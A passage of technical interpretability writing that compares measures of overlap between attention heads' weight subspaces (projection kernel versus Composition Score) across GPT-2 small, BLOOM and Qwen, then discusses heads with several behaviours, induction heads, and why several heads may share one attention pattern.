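If several heads do the same job, their weights might read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this with the projection kernel. Each query, key, value or output matrix of a head spans a subspace of the residual stream, with 64 dimensions out of 768 in GPT-2 small. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span two such subspaces, the projection kernel is

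$$\mathrm{PK}=\|U^\top U'\|_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between best-matching directions, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. Two random subspaces would score $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

The older Composition Score, from Elhage and colleagues, measures how strongly one head's output can affect another head:

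$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\|W'W\|_F}{\|W'\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

The Composition Score gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are large. Suppose a head writes along one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 1. A later head that reads the strong direction with strength 10 and an unrelated one with strength 1 has a Composition Score of 0.99 with the first head, although they share only one direction. Another later head that reads both of the first head's directions, but with strengths 1 and 10, has a score of 0.14. The projection kernel is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

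Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether each measure could recover the types of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and did the same for two other small models. In one test, they compared earlier heads' outputs with later heads' queries, keys and values, and checked whether the highest-scoring pairs contained heads from the circuit. In the other, they compared matrices of the same kind, such as queries with queries, and checked whether the heads in high-scoring pairs had the same job. They scored the rankings with PR-AUC, which is higher when the top of the ranking contains more correct pairs, and ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a correct pair ranks above an incorrect one.

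| Model | Measure | Heads in the circuit (PR-AUC) | Same job (PR-AUC) | Same job (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.047 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2 small | Composition Score | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.785 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.268 | 0.027 | 0.866 |
| BLOOM-560M | Composition Score | 0.141 | 0.003 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection kernel | 0.251 | 0.032 | 0.781 |
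| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Composition Score | 0.190 | 0.005 | 0.804 |

The projection kernel does better in every comparison except that of outputs with values, where it scores 0.289 and a measure based on the full matrices scores 0.428. In GPT-2 small, a quarter of the heads have a label, so guessing would score about 0.25 in the first test, and the Composition Score hardly improves on that.

Heads with the same job tend to use the same dimensions, but this overlap doesn't reliably identify them. Pairs with the same label are rare (only 15 of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs consist of two induction heads), so a PR-AUC of 0.047 is well above chance, but it still means that most high-ranking pairs don't have the same label.

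The projection kernel also ignores signs. Reversing the sign of a name mover's output matrix would turn it into a negative name mover, yet the two output subspaces would be identical and score 64. Reversing the sign of a head's query matrix would make it attend most to the tokens it used to attend to least, also without lowering the score.

The output of an S-inhibition head in layer 8 overlaps strongly with the queries of a name mover in layer 9 and two backup name movers in layer 10. This overlap in the weights suggests that the three later heads receive the same signal to avoid "John", as we would expect if a shared input makes their patterns change together.

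### Heads with several jobs

Labels such as "name mover" come from one type of sentence, and a head may do other things elsewhere. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. An early-layer head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line turned out to have three behaviours:

- From a line break, it attends to a previous line break.
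- From the end of a long word, it attends to the word's earlier part, for example from "ability" to "interpret".
- In a year that the model splits into two tokens, it attends from the second part to the first, as from "776" to "1".

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that they are different functions. But the description is incomplete, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

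Whether a head like this resembles another can depend on the text. Suppose a second head links only line breaks. If the first head is active at 40 tokens in a poem and 30 of them are line breaks, the two heads could match on 75 per cent of those tokens. In a history book where only 2 of the 40 are line breaks, they could match on 5 per cent. If many heads combined unrelated behaviours in different ways, similarity should vary considerably with the type of text. Stable similarity suggests that such heads are uncommon, that similar heads share most of their behaviours, or that the test texts contain similar mixtures of tokens.

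Other heads have behaviours that only look unrelated. One head seemed to pick the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, it also helps classify sentiment and helps with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attends to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copies it. They think this is probably a single general function, but they have checked only a few examples.

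Induction heads do the same job, copying what followed an earlier match, but their attention patterns can differ. Those in early layers often match exact tokens. One in a later layer matches rhymes, so in a poem it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The two types could look like duplicates on a text that repeats itself word for word, but an exact-match head would have nothing to copy in the poem.

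Heads can attend to the same token for different reasons. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Another head might attend to the same "a" because it is an article. The two heads' patterns would match in this text, although the heads respond to different information.

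Luger and colleagues present only a few heads in detail, so we don't know how common any of these cases are. They also note that a head with several behaviours isn't necessarily evidence of superposition. A head can write each behaviour's result along a different direction, so later layers can separate the results without using other heads' outputs.

### The same tokens, different information

Having several heads with the same attention pattern can be useful even if none of them is a spare or a backup. Suppose heads $g$ and $h$ in one layer both have the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Together, they add to token $i$ the sum

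$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_j\,\big(W_{OV}^{g}+W_{OV}^{h}\big)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, each head's value-output matrix has a rank of at most 128, so one head can pass on at most 128 independent numbers about a token whose vector has 4,096. The sum of two such matrices can have a rank of 256. If a task requires more information about "Mary" than one head can carry, the model could therefore use several heads that all attend to her name.

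This reason does not apply to heads that share keys and values. If two heads $g$ and $h$ in a key-value group have identical patterns on every text, their combined matrix is $W_V(W_O^g+W_O^h)$, which still has rank at most 128. They are exactly equivalent to one head with output matrix $W_O^g+W_O^h$. If division of labour is a major cause of similar patterns, we should find it mainly between heads in different groups.

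There is good evidence that heads with similar patterns often pass on different information. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7B, making similar heads share values as well as patterns reduced accuracy far more than making them share patterns alone. Shaikh and colleagues found that training makes key weights overlap much more than value weights, which supports the same conclusion. The negative name movers are the most extreme case, since replacing their output with a name mover's would reverse their effect.

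Removing heads individually and in pairs would help show how often each explanation applies. Removing two heads that divide the work should do about as much damage as the two separate removals combined, while removing two duplicates should do much more. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so division of labour alone can't explain that group. Running the same test on the most similar pairs in Llama or Qwen, with the sink removed from the similarity score, could show whether those heads duplicate work or use the same tokens differently.
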